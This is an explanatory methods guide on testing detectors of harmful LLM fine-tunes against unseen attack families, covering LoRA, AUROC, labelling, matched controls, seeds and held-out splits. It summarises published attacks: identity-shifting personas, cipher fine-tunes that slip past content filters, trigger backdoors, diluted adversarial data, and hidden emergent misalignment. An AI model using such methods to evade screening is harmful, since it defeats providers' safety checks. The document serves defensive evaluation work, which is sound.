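# Testing detectors of harmful fine-tunes on attack families they have not seen

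## Fine-tune detectors and the problem of unseen attacks

Fine-tuning means further training an existing language model on a fairly small set of examples, usually to make it better at one job, such as answering customers in a certain format or predicting what a protein does. The original model is called the base model, and the result is called a fine-tune. Fine-tuning can also remove the safety training that makes a model decline harmful requests, or plant behaviour that its users never asked for. A fine-tune detector is a method for deciding whether a given fine-tune is harmful in either of these ways. Defenders generally assume the base model is trustworthy and look only for harm that the fine-tuning added.

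### Who fine-tunes, and who screens

One way to fine-tune a model is through a provider's service. The customer uploads a file of example prompts and answers (OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets the minimum at ten), and the provider trains the model. The customer can then send requests to the new model but doesn't receive its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Because the provider hosts the fine-tune, it has a reason to screen it, and it is well placed to do so because it holds the training file, the base model and the fine-tune. On its Azure service, Microsoft checks the training data, fails the job if harmful content exceeds a set severity, and tests the finished model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI's *Safety checks* documentation likewise commits the company to checking all fine-tuned models.

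OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. Since May 7, 2026, it has refused fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one, and from January 6, 2027, even active customers will be unable to start new jobs, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* notice. Existing fine-tunes will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Much of the research on harmful fine-tuning used this service, but any company that trains models on its customers' data faces the same problem.

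The other route is through public repositories such as Hugging Face, where anyone can post an adapter, a small file of added weights that a user attaches to a base model on their own machine. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) reports that there were over 10,000 adapters there by January 2024. Here the repository's operators and the people downloading adapters want them screened. They have the weights but rarely the training data, and operators with thousands of uploads may not want to run each one.

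The two routes also differ in who the victim is. The attacker a provider faces is the customer, who knows exactly how to query the fine-tune and wants harmful answers from it. An attacker who posts an adapter wants it to misbehave when a stranger uses it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists two more points of entry: slipping bad examples into data that someone else will train on, and editing a model's weights directly.

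### LoRA and the weight update

A language model consists largely of matrices. Each matrix W turns an input vector x into an output Wx. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of every matrix. The weight update ΔW is the matrix after fine-tuning minus the matrix before.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper procedure, low-rank adaptation, which is now a standard way to make adapters. It freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product serves as the update:

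ΔW = BA, so that the new output is Wx + BAx.

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank of the adapter, and the person training it picks a small one. With d = k = 3 and r = 1, an adapter might look like this:

```
    [2]                           [2  -2   6]
B = [0]    A = [1  -1   3]   BA = [0   0   0]
    [1]                           [1  -1   3]
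```

Six trained numbers fix all nine entries of the update, and every row of BA is a multiple of A. For the input x = (1, 1, 1), the product Ax is 3, and the adapter adds (6, 0, 3) to whatever the frozen matrix puts out. (In practice a constant scales BA; here it is 1.)

The saving is trivial at this size but large at the sizes used in real models. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) gives the number of trained values as r(d + k), compared with d × k for full fine-tuning. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 131,072, less than 1% as many.

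Adapters are convenient to screen because the small file contains the whole difference from the trusted base. But doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A leaves BA unchanged, so a detector that takes B and A as separate inputs could classify two fine-tunes differently even though they behave identically. Using the product BA as the input avoids this. A user can also merge the adapter into W, and a defender then needs the original base model to recover ΔW by subtraction.

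### How a fine-tune becomes harmful

The crudest method is to train a model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples. The share of test requests that received a fully harmful answer rose from 1.8% to 88.8%.

Identity-shifting attacks contain no harmful text. The examples train the model to adopt a persona defined by obedience, but show it obeying only harmless instructions. Once a user invokes the persona, the model obeys harmful requests too. Training on ten such examples raised the same model's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 87.3%.

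An attacker can also hide a few adversarial examples in a large benign training set. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, built such a set with 1% adversarial data. A reviewer who reads twenty random examples from it has about an 82% chance of seeing no adversarial ones.

A backdoor makes a model behave harmfully in response to a trigger that the attacker knows, and normally otherwise. The trigger may be a rare word, but Li and colleagues also record topics, long templates and cues in another language. After Qi and colleagues put a backdoor into GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model gave fully harmful answers to 4.2% of requests without the trigger and 63.3% of the same requests with it. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a similar contrast in backdoored LoRA adapters, which work normally on inputs without the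 trigger.

In a cipher attack, the attacker first uses harmless text to teach the model an encoding, then trains it on harmful requests and answers written in that encoding. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) explains that some encodings look like ordinary English, so neither a human reader nor a content filter can spot the harmful content. The fine-tuned model still refuses the same requests when they are written in plain language.

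Fine-tuning on narrow bad data sometimes has broad effects. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o, after training on insecure code, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same result by training on wrong advice about health, law and car maintenance. According to *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), the leading explanation is that the training amplifies internal features for misaligned characters, which the model learned in pre-training. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes earlier work in which diluting the bad data, or adding benign training afterwards, hid the misalignment from general tests while it persisted on prompts resembling the training context.

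In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with some trait generates sequences of numbers, and a "student" trained on those numbers can acquire the trait, as long as the two share a base model (*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, 2026). A misaligned teacher could pass on its misalignment this way, but it is doubtful how reliably. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested open-weight models with harmless traits, such as a fondness for cats. They found that transfer peaked at an intermediate LoRA rank, vanished under full fine-tuning, and largely disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and testing.

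Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals when nobody intends an attack. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass over Alpaca, a popular collection of ordinary instructions, and its rate of fully harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Whoever builds a test set decides whether to label such a fine-tune harmful or benign, and that choice affects every error rate measured on the set.

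Asking each fine-tune a list of harmful questions will catch some attacks and miss others. It immediately reveals training on openly harmful examples, but it reveals a backdoor or a cipher only if the defender includes the trigger or writes in the cipher, which Egler and colleagues call attack-specific elicitation. Unlike the attacker, who can always do this, the defender first has to guess the trigger or cipher or work it out.

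### What detectors read, and what their makers fitted them on

A detector can use the weights alone. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reduces an adapter to twenty statistics, most of which measure the size of the update or how concentrated it is in a few directions, and feeds them to a logistic regression. This takes little compute and does not require knowing the trigger, but the result gives little idea of what the fine-tune would do.

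Other detectors use activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes while processing an input. The cipher study trains a probe (a simple linear classifier) on activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The probe classifies individual requests, so someone has to combine its results on many requests to classify the fine-tune. Wang and colleagues assess the fine-tune more directly by measuring how much a "toxic persona" feature rises, on average over 44 prompts, between the base model and the fine-tune.

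Some detectors read the training data, so a repository that never receives the data cannot use them. These detectors include ordinary content filters and subtler methods. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents one of the subtler methods, SALVE, which recovers harmful instructions from ciphered training data by approximating in text what training on that data would do.

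Behavioural detectors query the fine-tune and judge its answers. The auditing agent of Egler and colleagues is a language model that questions the fine-tune and its base model. It can also inspect the training file, so it belongs to two of these groups. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) instead trains an adapter that makes a fine-tune describe its own learned behaviour.

How a detector is built matters at least as much for unseen attacks. Many detectors learn a boundary between fine-tunes labelled harmful and benign. Others learn only from benign fine-tunes and flag whatever falls outside the usual range. These cannot overfit to known attacks, but they may flag a harmless fine-tune just because it is unusual. A third kind, such as a prompted auditor or a fixed rule, involves no fitting.

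That last description may be misleading, because somebody chose the prompt, the feature or the cut-off, perhaps with attacks in mind. Wang and colleagues trained no classifier on fine-tunes, but they selected their features by ranking candidates on how much they rose across nine misaligned models. They also report that the features separate misaligned from aligned models among the models they analysed. For testing on unseen attacks, this amounts to fitting on labelled attacks.

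### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

Nearly every detector gives each fine-tune a score, with a higher score meaning more suspicious. The detector flags fine-tunes that score at or above a threshold and passes the rest. The true positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of harmful fine-tunes that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign fine-tunes that it flags.

Suppose a tester scores ten fine-tunes, five benign and five carrying an attack that is new to the detector (the numbers are invented).

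| Fine-tunes | Scores |
|---|---|
| Benign | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 |
| Harmful, new attack | 0.25, 0.32, 0.35, 0.38, 0.41 |

With a threshold of 0.28, the detector flags four of the five harmful fine-tunes and one of the five benign ones, for a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.31 removes the false positive, and the detector still flags four of the harmful fine-tunes.

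AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises the ranking without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful fine-tune scores above a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. The five harmful and five benign fine-tunes here form 25 pairs. The harmful fine-tune at 0.25 scores above four benign ones and below the one at 0.30, and the other four harmful ones score above all five benign ones. The harmful fine-tune therefore scores higher in 24 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.96. Chance would give 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the detector ranks the benign fine-tunes as more suspicious.

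A detector with an AUROC of 0.96 can still miss every new attack, because its makers have to set the threshold before the attack arrives. When the validation scores separate cleanly, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues put the threshold a quarter of the way from the highest benign score to the lowest poisoned score. Suppose the highest benign score among the earlier fine-tunes was 0.30 and the lowest score for a known attack was 0.90. The threshold is then 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.45. It makes no errors on the known fine-tunes. On the ten new ones, where the AUROC is 0.96, it raises no false alarms but misses every attack, since the highest harmful score is 0.41.

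In this example, a threshold fixed from benign scores alone, just above 0.30, would have caught four of the five. This seems a better rule for unseen attacks, though it relies on future benign fine-tunes resembling those already scored. A threshold transfers if it was set on known fine-tunes and still gives the intended error rates on new ones. AUROC does not measure this. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), which describes an audit method for poisoned fine-tunes, tested it directly by applying the method's threshold unchanged to a second family of models, where it flagged one of nine clean models. With only nine clean models, the true false positive rate could be anywhere from under 1% to well over 20%.

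AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. In a repository of 10,000 adapters, ten of them harmful, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would flag nine harmful adapters and about a hundred harmless ones. At a 10% false positive rate, it would flag about a thousand harmless ones, so only low false positive rates are practical. Detectors with equal AUROCs can differ widely at those rates. Two versions of the auditing agent that Egler and colleagues tested both had an AUROC of 0.811, but at a 1% false positive rate one detected 4.2% of attacks and the other 56.2%.

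### Why success on known attacks need not carry over

Moving the threshold can make a detector useful again if it still ranks new attacks above benign fine-tunes. It cannot help much if the ranking itself fails, which we should sometimes expect because detectors don't measure harm directly. Calling a fine-tune harmful is a judgement about what it does for or to people, while a detector measures things like singular values, activations, or words in a file. The detector is fitted to whatever features separate the harmful examples in its training data from the benign ones. Those features may be shared by harmful fine-tunes in general, or they may only reflect how one group of attackers or researchers made theirs.

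The detector in the backdoor study by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues classified every test adapter correctly, but the poisoned test adapters used the same two triggers as the adapters it was trained on, so the result does not show whether it would catch unseen attacks. A backdoor with a fixed trigger and a fixed response is a simple mapping, which plausibly leaves a concentrated update. A cipher fine-tune has to teach the model a whole new way of writing, so it need not leave the same kind of update.

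The problem is easier to see in data filters. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge training examples, and it gave all 100 openly harmful ones the highest harmfulness score but flagged none of the identity-shifting examples, which did comparable damage. Anyone who had tested it only on the openly harmful examples would have concluded that it was a perfect detector.

There is also reason to expect some carry-over, because different attacks may work through the same internal mechanism. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature active in every emergently misaligned model they examined, whatever the subject of the bad advice. However, those models all went wrong by the same mechanism, and the evidence across mechanisms is less encouraging. Li and colleagues tested several kinds of defence, not just detectors, and found that a defence built for one phase of fine-tuning rarely worked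 against attacks from another.

So a provider or repository needs to know how well a detector does on a held-out family. This is a group of attacks that share one mechanism, none of which the detector's makers used to train it, choose its features or set its threshold.

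## Choosing and verifying the harmful and benign fine-tunes

Testing a detector requires a set of harmful fine-tunes and a set of benign ones, and in practice testers train most of these themselves. Fine-tunes don't always turn out as intended. Also, if the two sets differ in some way unrelated to harm, a detector can score perfectly by using that difference alone.

### Three ways to label a fine-tune

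A tester can label a fine-tune as harmful or benign by what its maker was trying to do, what the training data contained, or how the finished model behaves. All three give the same label for a crude attack, where the maker wanted a model that answers harmful requests, trained it on harmful answers, and got one. They give different labels in cases like the following.

| Case | Maker's intent | Training data | Measured behaviour |
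|---|---|---|---|
| A backdoor that failed to take | Harmful | Harmful | Benign |
| An ordinary job that weakened refusals | Benign | Benign | Harmful |
| A working backdoor whose trigger the tester doesn't know | Harmful, though the tester may not know it | Harmful, if the tester can see the data and spots the trigger | Benign, wrongly |

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* includes a useful example of a failed attack. Its adapters classify prompts as harmless or as injection attempts (text written to hijack a model), and the backdoor is meant to make an adapter classify any injection that starts with a certain phrase as harmless. With five poisoned examples among about 550, the trigger had no effect, and the study's behavioural detector gave the adapter about the same score as a clean one. That result is a miss if the adapter is labelled by intent or training data, but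 correct if it is labelled by behaviour.

Both readings can be sensible. A provider might well want to know that a customer tried to plant a backdoor, whereas a backdoor that doesn't work harms nobody who downloads the model. Failed attacks are also probably rarer in repositories than in laboratories. Sun and colleagues assume that an attacker measures the attack's success rate, and such an attacker has little reason to publish a model if the attack failed.

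Labelling by behaviour also has a weakness, because it covers only the behaviour that somebody measured. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, trained adapters to prefer answers that human raters had rejected, eight using reversed harmlessness ratings and six using reversed helpfulness ratings. On a benchmark of harmful requests, the harmlessness adapters complied 26.6% of the time on average, against 11.2% for ten adapters with normal training. The helpfulness adapters complied 15.3% of the time, a rise of 4.1 points, which is well short of the ten points that Paul had set in advance as the mark of a real effect. The helpfulness adapters may still make a model less useful, but the benchmark doesn't measure usefulness.

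Unknown triggers are mostly a problem with other people's fine-tunes, because testers who build their own backdoors know the triggers. If a tester labels someone else's backdoored fine-tune "benign" because it behaved well, a detector trained on that label learns to ignore the pattern it should catch. It would be safer to mark such a fine-tune as unverified and keep it out of the training set.

The choice of label determines what a detector learns to detect. A detector trained on intent labels learns the traces of attempted attacks, some of which had no effect and may have left no trace. One trained on data labels learns the traces of certain kinds of training example, so it will tend to classify a fine-tune as benign if its data looked innocent. One trained on behaviour labels tends to learn whatever accompanies harmful answers on the chosen benchmark, including the after-effects of ordinary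 training.

A workable compromise is to label each fine-tune by its intent, data and behaviour, and build the main test from those whose intent and behaviour agree. Requiring the data to look harmful as well would exclude the cipher and identity-shifting attacks, which are among the most important to test. Failed attacks and benign fine-tunes that made the model less safe form two side groups. The tester leaves both out of the headline figures but reports how often the detector flags each, so readers who would have labelled them differently can recalculate the results.

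### Ordinary fine-tuning that weakens refusals

The side group of benign jobs that weaken safety may be large. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that ordinary Alpaca training made GPT-3.5 Turbo much more likely to give harmful answers. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Alpaca and on Dolly, another collection of general instructions. They used versions of the data without safety-related questions. Harmful compliance rose substantially in every combination of model and data.

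The Llama model was also trained on its own answers to the same questions, and its harmful compliance rose only slightly. This suggests that most of the damage comes from answers whose content or format is new to the model, and little from the mechanics of training.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, report much faster damage. After training on just 100 harmless examples, models that had refused almost all harmful requests complied with up to 85.7% of them. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%, so a customer might not notice the damage. Guo and colleagues found that random examples, and even those whose effect on the weights conflicts least with safety training, did about as much damage as the few unusual, high-conflict examples that earlier work had blamed. A tester therefore can't solve the problem by removing a few bad examples.

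*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), however, found only modest damage from ordinary benign data, and much more from specially built examples that passed a harm filter. It is fairly well established that benign fine-tuning does some damage, but not how much, so a tester has to measure each benign fine-tune rather than infer the damage from its recipe.

Egler and colleagues labelled their Alpaca and low-resource-language fine-tunes benign, so an alarm on either counted as an error. But they acknowledged that the auditing agent's reasons were sometimes justified, because it had found that the model's refusals had in fact weakened.

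### Checking that an attack works

Verification starts with a benchmark of harmful requests, such as HEx-PHI, which has 330 requests in 11 categories, or SORRY-Bench, which has 440 in 44. An attack with a different aim needs a measure suited to that aim, such as the share of injections that a backdoored classifier lets through.

The tester puts the requests to the fine-tune twice, once as plain text and once with attack-specific elicitation. If the answers come back in cipher, the tester decodes them before grading, as in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*. The base model then goes through the same two runs. For a backdoor, the rates of harmful answers might look like this (the numbers are invented):

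| | Plain requests | Requests with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 5% |
| Fine-tune | 3% | 61% |

The attack's strength is 61 minus 5, or 56 percentage points. The base model's row matters because base models can also comply with some harmful requests. Paul found that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct already complied with certain hateful or violent requests framed as educational, and that healthy adapters did the same.

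Benign fine-tunes should go through this procedure too, including the triggers and ciphers. If a system prompt also jailbreaks harmless models, its success on a supposedly harmful one is weak evidence that the model is harmful. It's also worth testing each benign fine-tune on its own task, as the cipher study does, because a fine-tune that learned nothing is too easy a control.

Automatic judges can both miss harmful output and flag harmless output. Paul also made some adapters by writing directions from the model's activations straight into the weights, and these adapters could no longer produce coherent language. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, labeled 99.4% of their output unsafe, while GPT-4o labeled none of 300 responses harmful.

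Missing answers can make a model look safer than it is, because a missing answer isn't a refusal. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports comparatively low unsafe rates for VibeThinker-3B, 18.3% and 14.5% on two benchmarks. But the evaluation recorded an answer to only 63.8% and 82.1% of the requests, compared with at least 94% for every other model.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found in an audit of 21 open-weight models that how borderline answers are classified depends heavily on the choice of judge. Using two judges and reading a sample of answers by hand would catch the worst discrepancies. The answers themselves are also noisy. Fraser and colleagues ran the same benchmark five times on each model and found that the results varied, generally more for fine-tuned models than for their base models. To reduce this noise, a tester can average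 several runs or turn off random sampling.

The tester should set an inclusion rule before seeing any results. For example, an attack might count as harmful if its elicited rate is at least 20 points above the base model's, and a control as benign if no form of elicitation raises its rate by more than 5 points. With 330 requests and rates between 5% and 20%, chance can move the difference by about three to six points, so a stricter limit for benign controls would mostly accept or reject them by chance.

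Attacks that fall short of the 20 points are weak or failed, but the tester should keep them. Egler and colleagues confirmed that every attack worked before including it, and the cipher study dropped two ciphers that its model couldn't learn to use. Both choices are reasonable, but a test set of only strong attacks doesn't show how well a detector catches weaker ones.

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, the behavioural detector missed four or five of 30 backdoored adapters, depending on the statistic, when none of its probes resembled the trigger. Every adapter it missed had between 15 and 19 poisoned examples, a range in which the attack was unreliable. Reporting the detection rate separately for each band of attack strength helps reveal this pattern, which a single rate hides.

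### Matched controls

The best control for a harmful fine-tune is a benign one that has the same base model, dataset, format, example length, training method and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), and lacks only the harmful ingredient. The clean adapters in the LoRA backdoor study come close, since they come from the same 546 examples and the same training set-up as the poisoned ones. But there are only four of them, and a detector that wrongly flags half of all clean adapters would still pass all four one time in sixteen.

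Without benign twins trained with the same recipe as the harmful fine-tunes, a detector can learn to recognize the recipe instead of the harm. Paul found that the size of the weight update grew with the number of training steps almost without exception. If a tester trained benign adapters for 500 steps and harmful ones for 1,000 (invented numbers), a detector that scored only the size of the update could separate the two groups by training length alone.

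| Adapters | Size of update |
|---|---|
| Benign, 500 steps | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 |
| Harmful, 1,000 steps | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 |
| Benign, 1,000 steps | 1.7, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2 |

The detector's AUROC is 1.0 against the 500-step controls but 0.5 against the 1,000-step controls, because it measures only training length, not harm.

Real test sets contain gaps of this kind. In Egler and colleagues' set, three of the eight attacks ran for ten passes over the data, while no benign job ran for more than three. This probably mattered little for their auditor, which doesn't read weights. But if someone reproduced the set on an open model to test a weight-based detector, the detector could use training length as a shortcut. The training method can also reveal the class. Paul compared healthy adapters made by ordinary supervised training with harmful ones made by training on preference pairs.

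One way to look for such shortcuts is to fit a simple classifier to the recipe alone (steps, learning rate, rank, number and length of examples), without any weights or answers. If it can tell harmful fine-tunes from benign ones, a detector may be able to do so from the same recipe differences rather than from signs of harm.

Varied controls are also useful, though they don't replace matched ones. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues fitted their detector on 400 benign adapters, 50 from each of eight datasets ranging from arithmetic and coding to sentiment classification. A good test set includes both a varied group like this, to show whether harmless differences between jobs set off false alarms, and twins, to show whether the detector has found the harm itself.

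### Hard negatives

A test set should include benign fine-tunes that look like attacks. Egler and colleagues used two. The first was trained on Kashmiri, a language with little training data, and sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were rarely coherent or helpful. The second was trained on insecure code written for educational purposes. This code resembles the data that cause emergent misalignment, but models trained on the educational version don't become broadly misaligned.

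A tester can easily make a benign cipher fine-tune by starting a cipher attack and stopping after its harmless first phase, which teaches the model the cipher without training it on harmful requests in that cipher. The tester still needs to check the resulting model, since it might comply with harmful requests in the cipher because nobody trained it to refuse them in that encoding.

As a benign counterpart to a backdoor, the tester can train a model to, for example, answer in a table or switch to formal language whenever a message begins with a certain tag. This has the same structure as a backdoor, but a customer might reasonably ask for the change in behaviour.

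Flagging harmless cipher fine-tunes may not always be a mistake. A provider could decide that hardly any honest customer needs to teach a model a secret code, and block all cipher training. A detector that flags harmless ciphers would then work as intended, but it would be detecting ciphers, so the tester shouldn't count its success as evidence that it recognises harm.

### Adapters made by strangers

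According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of community adapters. Their creators use different scripts, datasets and settings, and a detector for a repository has to work on all these adapters. Yet that study, Paul, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues all calibrated their weight-based detectors on adapters they had trained themselves, so their results don't show how often these detectors would raise false alarms on public uploads.

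Weight-based scores could flag community adapters very often. In one developer's informal, unreviewed account, such a score flagged all 210 adapters it was run on. That is too little evidence to support a conclusion, but it is a good reason to run the test properly.

The main difficulty is that nobody knows for certain which public adapters are clean. But if harmful ones are rare, a tester can presume a random sample is benign, run the plain benchmark on it, and inspect by hand whatever the detector flags. Three undiscovered backdoors in a sample of 300 would shift the measured false positive rate by about one percentage point at most. The sample should include many uploaders, since fifty adapters made with one person's script provide little more evidence than one.

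### Dose and seeds

The dose is the amount of harmful material in a fine-tune, measured as a share of the examples or a number of training steps. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* measured a detailed dose curve for its backdoor on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It used three random seeds for each dose from 15 to 24, and the seed determined which examples were poisoned, the adapter's starting weights and the order of the data.

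| Poisoned examples | Mean attack success | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | one seed only |
| 15 | 31% | 9 points |
| 20 | 73% | 17 points |
| 22 | 69% | 22 points |
| 24 | 94% | 6 points |
| 25 | 100% | one seed only |

In the middle of this range, whether the attack works is partly luck. Mean accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed around 95% throughout, so routine testing wouldn't reveal which adapters had working backdoors. The effect of a given dose also depends on the base model. Five poisoned examples had no effect on the 1.5-billion-parameter model but gave 58% attack success on a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. A tester who copies a dose from one base model to another may end up with only failed attacks or only saturated ones. A short pilot run on each base model would avoid this.

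Longer training has a similar effect. Paul varied it from 50 to 2,000 steps, and harmful compliance tracked training length almost perfectly before levelling off at about 1,000 steps. These runs shared a single seed, however, so they can't show how much of any one value was due to chance. The seed can make a large difference. Fraser and colleagues trained the same Llama model on the same data with the same settings, and after four epochs its harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. An inclusion rule with a cut-off of 0.80 would label the two runs differently.

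Differences between seeds can also hide the effect a detector is meant to measure. On the 7-billion-parameter model in the backdoor study, the seed affected the weight statistics more than the number of poisoned examples did, and the AUROC of the study's best weight feature fell from 1.000 to 0.65. It therefore makes sense to train the harmful fine-tunes and their benign twins on the same seeds. Using three doses plus zero, with five seeds each, would require 20 fine-tunes per recipe, which is practical for small adapters.

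### What counts as one observation

A benchmark of 330 requests produces 330 answers from each fine-tune, which help estimate how harmful that fine-tune is. But the detector produces one result per fine-tune, so ten fine-tunes supply ten observations, however many requests each one answers. Running the detector again on the same fine-tune measures the detector's consistency but does not add another independent observation.

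Even separate fine-tunes may be close relatives. The 150 saved models in the study by Fraser and colleagues came from 30 training runs, each saved after every epoch, and those runs covered only six combinations of base model and training data. A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much information such a set contains. If N fine-tunes come from recipes with m fine-tunes each, and the detector's scores within a recipe have correlation ρ, then

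effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If 50 fine-tunes come from ten recipes with five seeds each, and results from the same recipe have a correlation of 0.8, they are equivalent to 50 / 4.2, or about 12, independent fine-tunes. Adding recipes would raise this number, but adding seeds would barely change it.

The tester can count fine-tunes to support a claim that a detector catches new runs of a known recipe, but has to count recipes to support a claim that it catches recipes it has not seen. Most test sets have far fewer recipes than fine-tunes.

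### What to record for each fine-tune

- The base model and its exact version, with a hash of the adapter or weights.
- The recipe, the attack family if there is one, and the training run it came from if it is one of several checkpoints.
- The source, number, format and average length of the training examples, the share that is harmful, and the result of running a content filter over them.
- The training method, the adapter's rank and which matrices it changes, the learning rate, the number of steps and the seed.
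- Separate labels for intent, data and behaviour, with "unverified" as an option for each.
- The trigger, cipher or system prompt that elicits the behaviour.
- The rate of harmful answers to plain and to elicited requests, for both the fine-tune and its base model, and the attack strength that follows from them.
- The benchmark, the judges, the sampling settings, the number of repeats, and the share of requests that got a coherent answer.
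- Performance on the task that the fine-tune was supposedly for.
- The benign twin of each harmful fine-tune, or the reason it has none.
- For public adapters, the uploader and the date of download.
- For anything left out of the main test, the reason.

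## Keeping attack methods, datasets and base models apart

Even a test set of carefully verified fine-tunes gives a misleading result if the detector was built using very similar ones. Testers usually shuffle all the fine-tunes and set aside a random fifth for testing. Every attack, dataset and base model then appears in both the training and test sets, so the result only shows whether the detector recognises new runs of recipes used to build it. To find out whether it works on anything else, the tester has to decide which attacks, datasets or base models should be new in the test, and keep them out of every step of building the detector.

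### When a condition counts as held out

Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, a study of backdoor detection from adapter weights, treat each situation a detector may face as a separate task. The attack, the data, the base model, the adapter method and its rank together determine the task, and a task is unseen if it is not among the training tasks. We can write such a test condition as a tuple:

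c = (attack, dataset, base model, training method, adapter rank).

A benign fine-tune has "none" in the attack position, and a fully fine-tuned model has no rank. Two fine-tunes that differ only in their random seed have the same condition. Let C be the set of conditions that the detector's makers used for any purpose, including choosing features and setting the threshold. A condition c* is held out if it is not in C.

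This requirement is weak. Suppose C contains backdoors trained on news articles and ciphers trained on film reviews. A backdoor trained on film reviews then counts as a held-out condition, although the detector has already seen both backdoors and film reviews. A tester should say which components are new. A condition is new in its attack if no condition in C has that attack, and newness in the other four components is defined the same way.

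### How much a familiar dataset can help

Work on a related task, detecting malicious prompts, suggests how much this matters. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) trained linear probes on language models' activations to separate malicious prompts from benign ones, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Ordinary cross-validation splits the pooled prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. Leave-one-dataset-out trains on 17 of the datasets and tests on the remaining one.

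On Llama-3.1-8B, cross-validation gave an AUC of 0.996, while leave-one-dataset-out gave 0.912 when Fomin pooled the predictions for all the held-out datasets. Across four models, Fomin reports that cross-validation came out 8.0 to 16.5 points higher. (The rounded AUCs for the smallest model, 0.998 and 0.829, actually differ by 16.9.)

The probes could easily have identified the datasets. A classifier correctly identified a prompt's dataset 89.1% of the time using raw activations and 96.6% of the time using sparse-autoencoder features, which re-express the activations as a long list of mostly inactive features. Chance accuracy was 5.6%. Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so identifying one of them was enough to determine the label.

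That probably isn't the whole explanation. Accuracy also fell by 25 points on one dataset that was half malicious and half benign. And when Fomin removed the 14 features that looked most like dataset shortcuts, the AUC barely changed, so Fomin doesn't claim those shortcuts cause the gap.

This is only an analogy for fine-tune detectors. Fomin's probes classified single prompts, always processed by the same unmodified model. A fine-tune detector classifies whole models, and unless it takes the training file as input, it can detect a dataset only through the traces that training left in the weights or behaviour. Those traces may be fainter than a prompt's wording, which would make the gap smaller. But fine-tune test sets are far smaller and draw on fewer datasets, which could make it larger. A tester can check for the problem directly by training a classifier to predict, from the detector's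 features, which dataset each benign fine-tune was trained on. If its predictions are accurate, the detector could be using the dataset as a shortcut.

### A ladder of novelty

Testers use "unseen" for changes of very different sizes. The table lists these changes roughly in order of how large a person would judge them to be.

| What is new | Example | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | The same backdoor, trained again | The detector recognises a known recipe |
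| Trigger or cipher key | Another trigger word, or the same cipher with the letters reassigned | It did not just memorise one trigger or key |
| Attack method of the same kind | Trained on trigger words, tested on a trigger made of sentence structure | It uses something that different backdoors share |
| Kind of attack | Trained on backdoors, tested on ciphers | It uses something that different mechanisms share |
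| Training method | Trained on LoRA adapters, tested on full fine-tuning | Its signal doesn't depend on how the update was made |
| Base model | Trained on Llama fine-tunes, tested on Qwen fine-tunes | Its signal isn't specific to one model's weights |

The last two rows can combine with any of the others. Testing a detector on a familiar attack but an unfamiliar base model is different from testing it on an unfamiliar attack and a familiar base model, and neither test is obviously harder.

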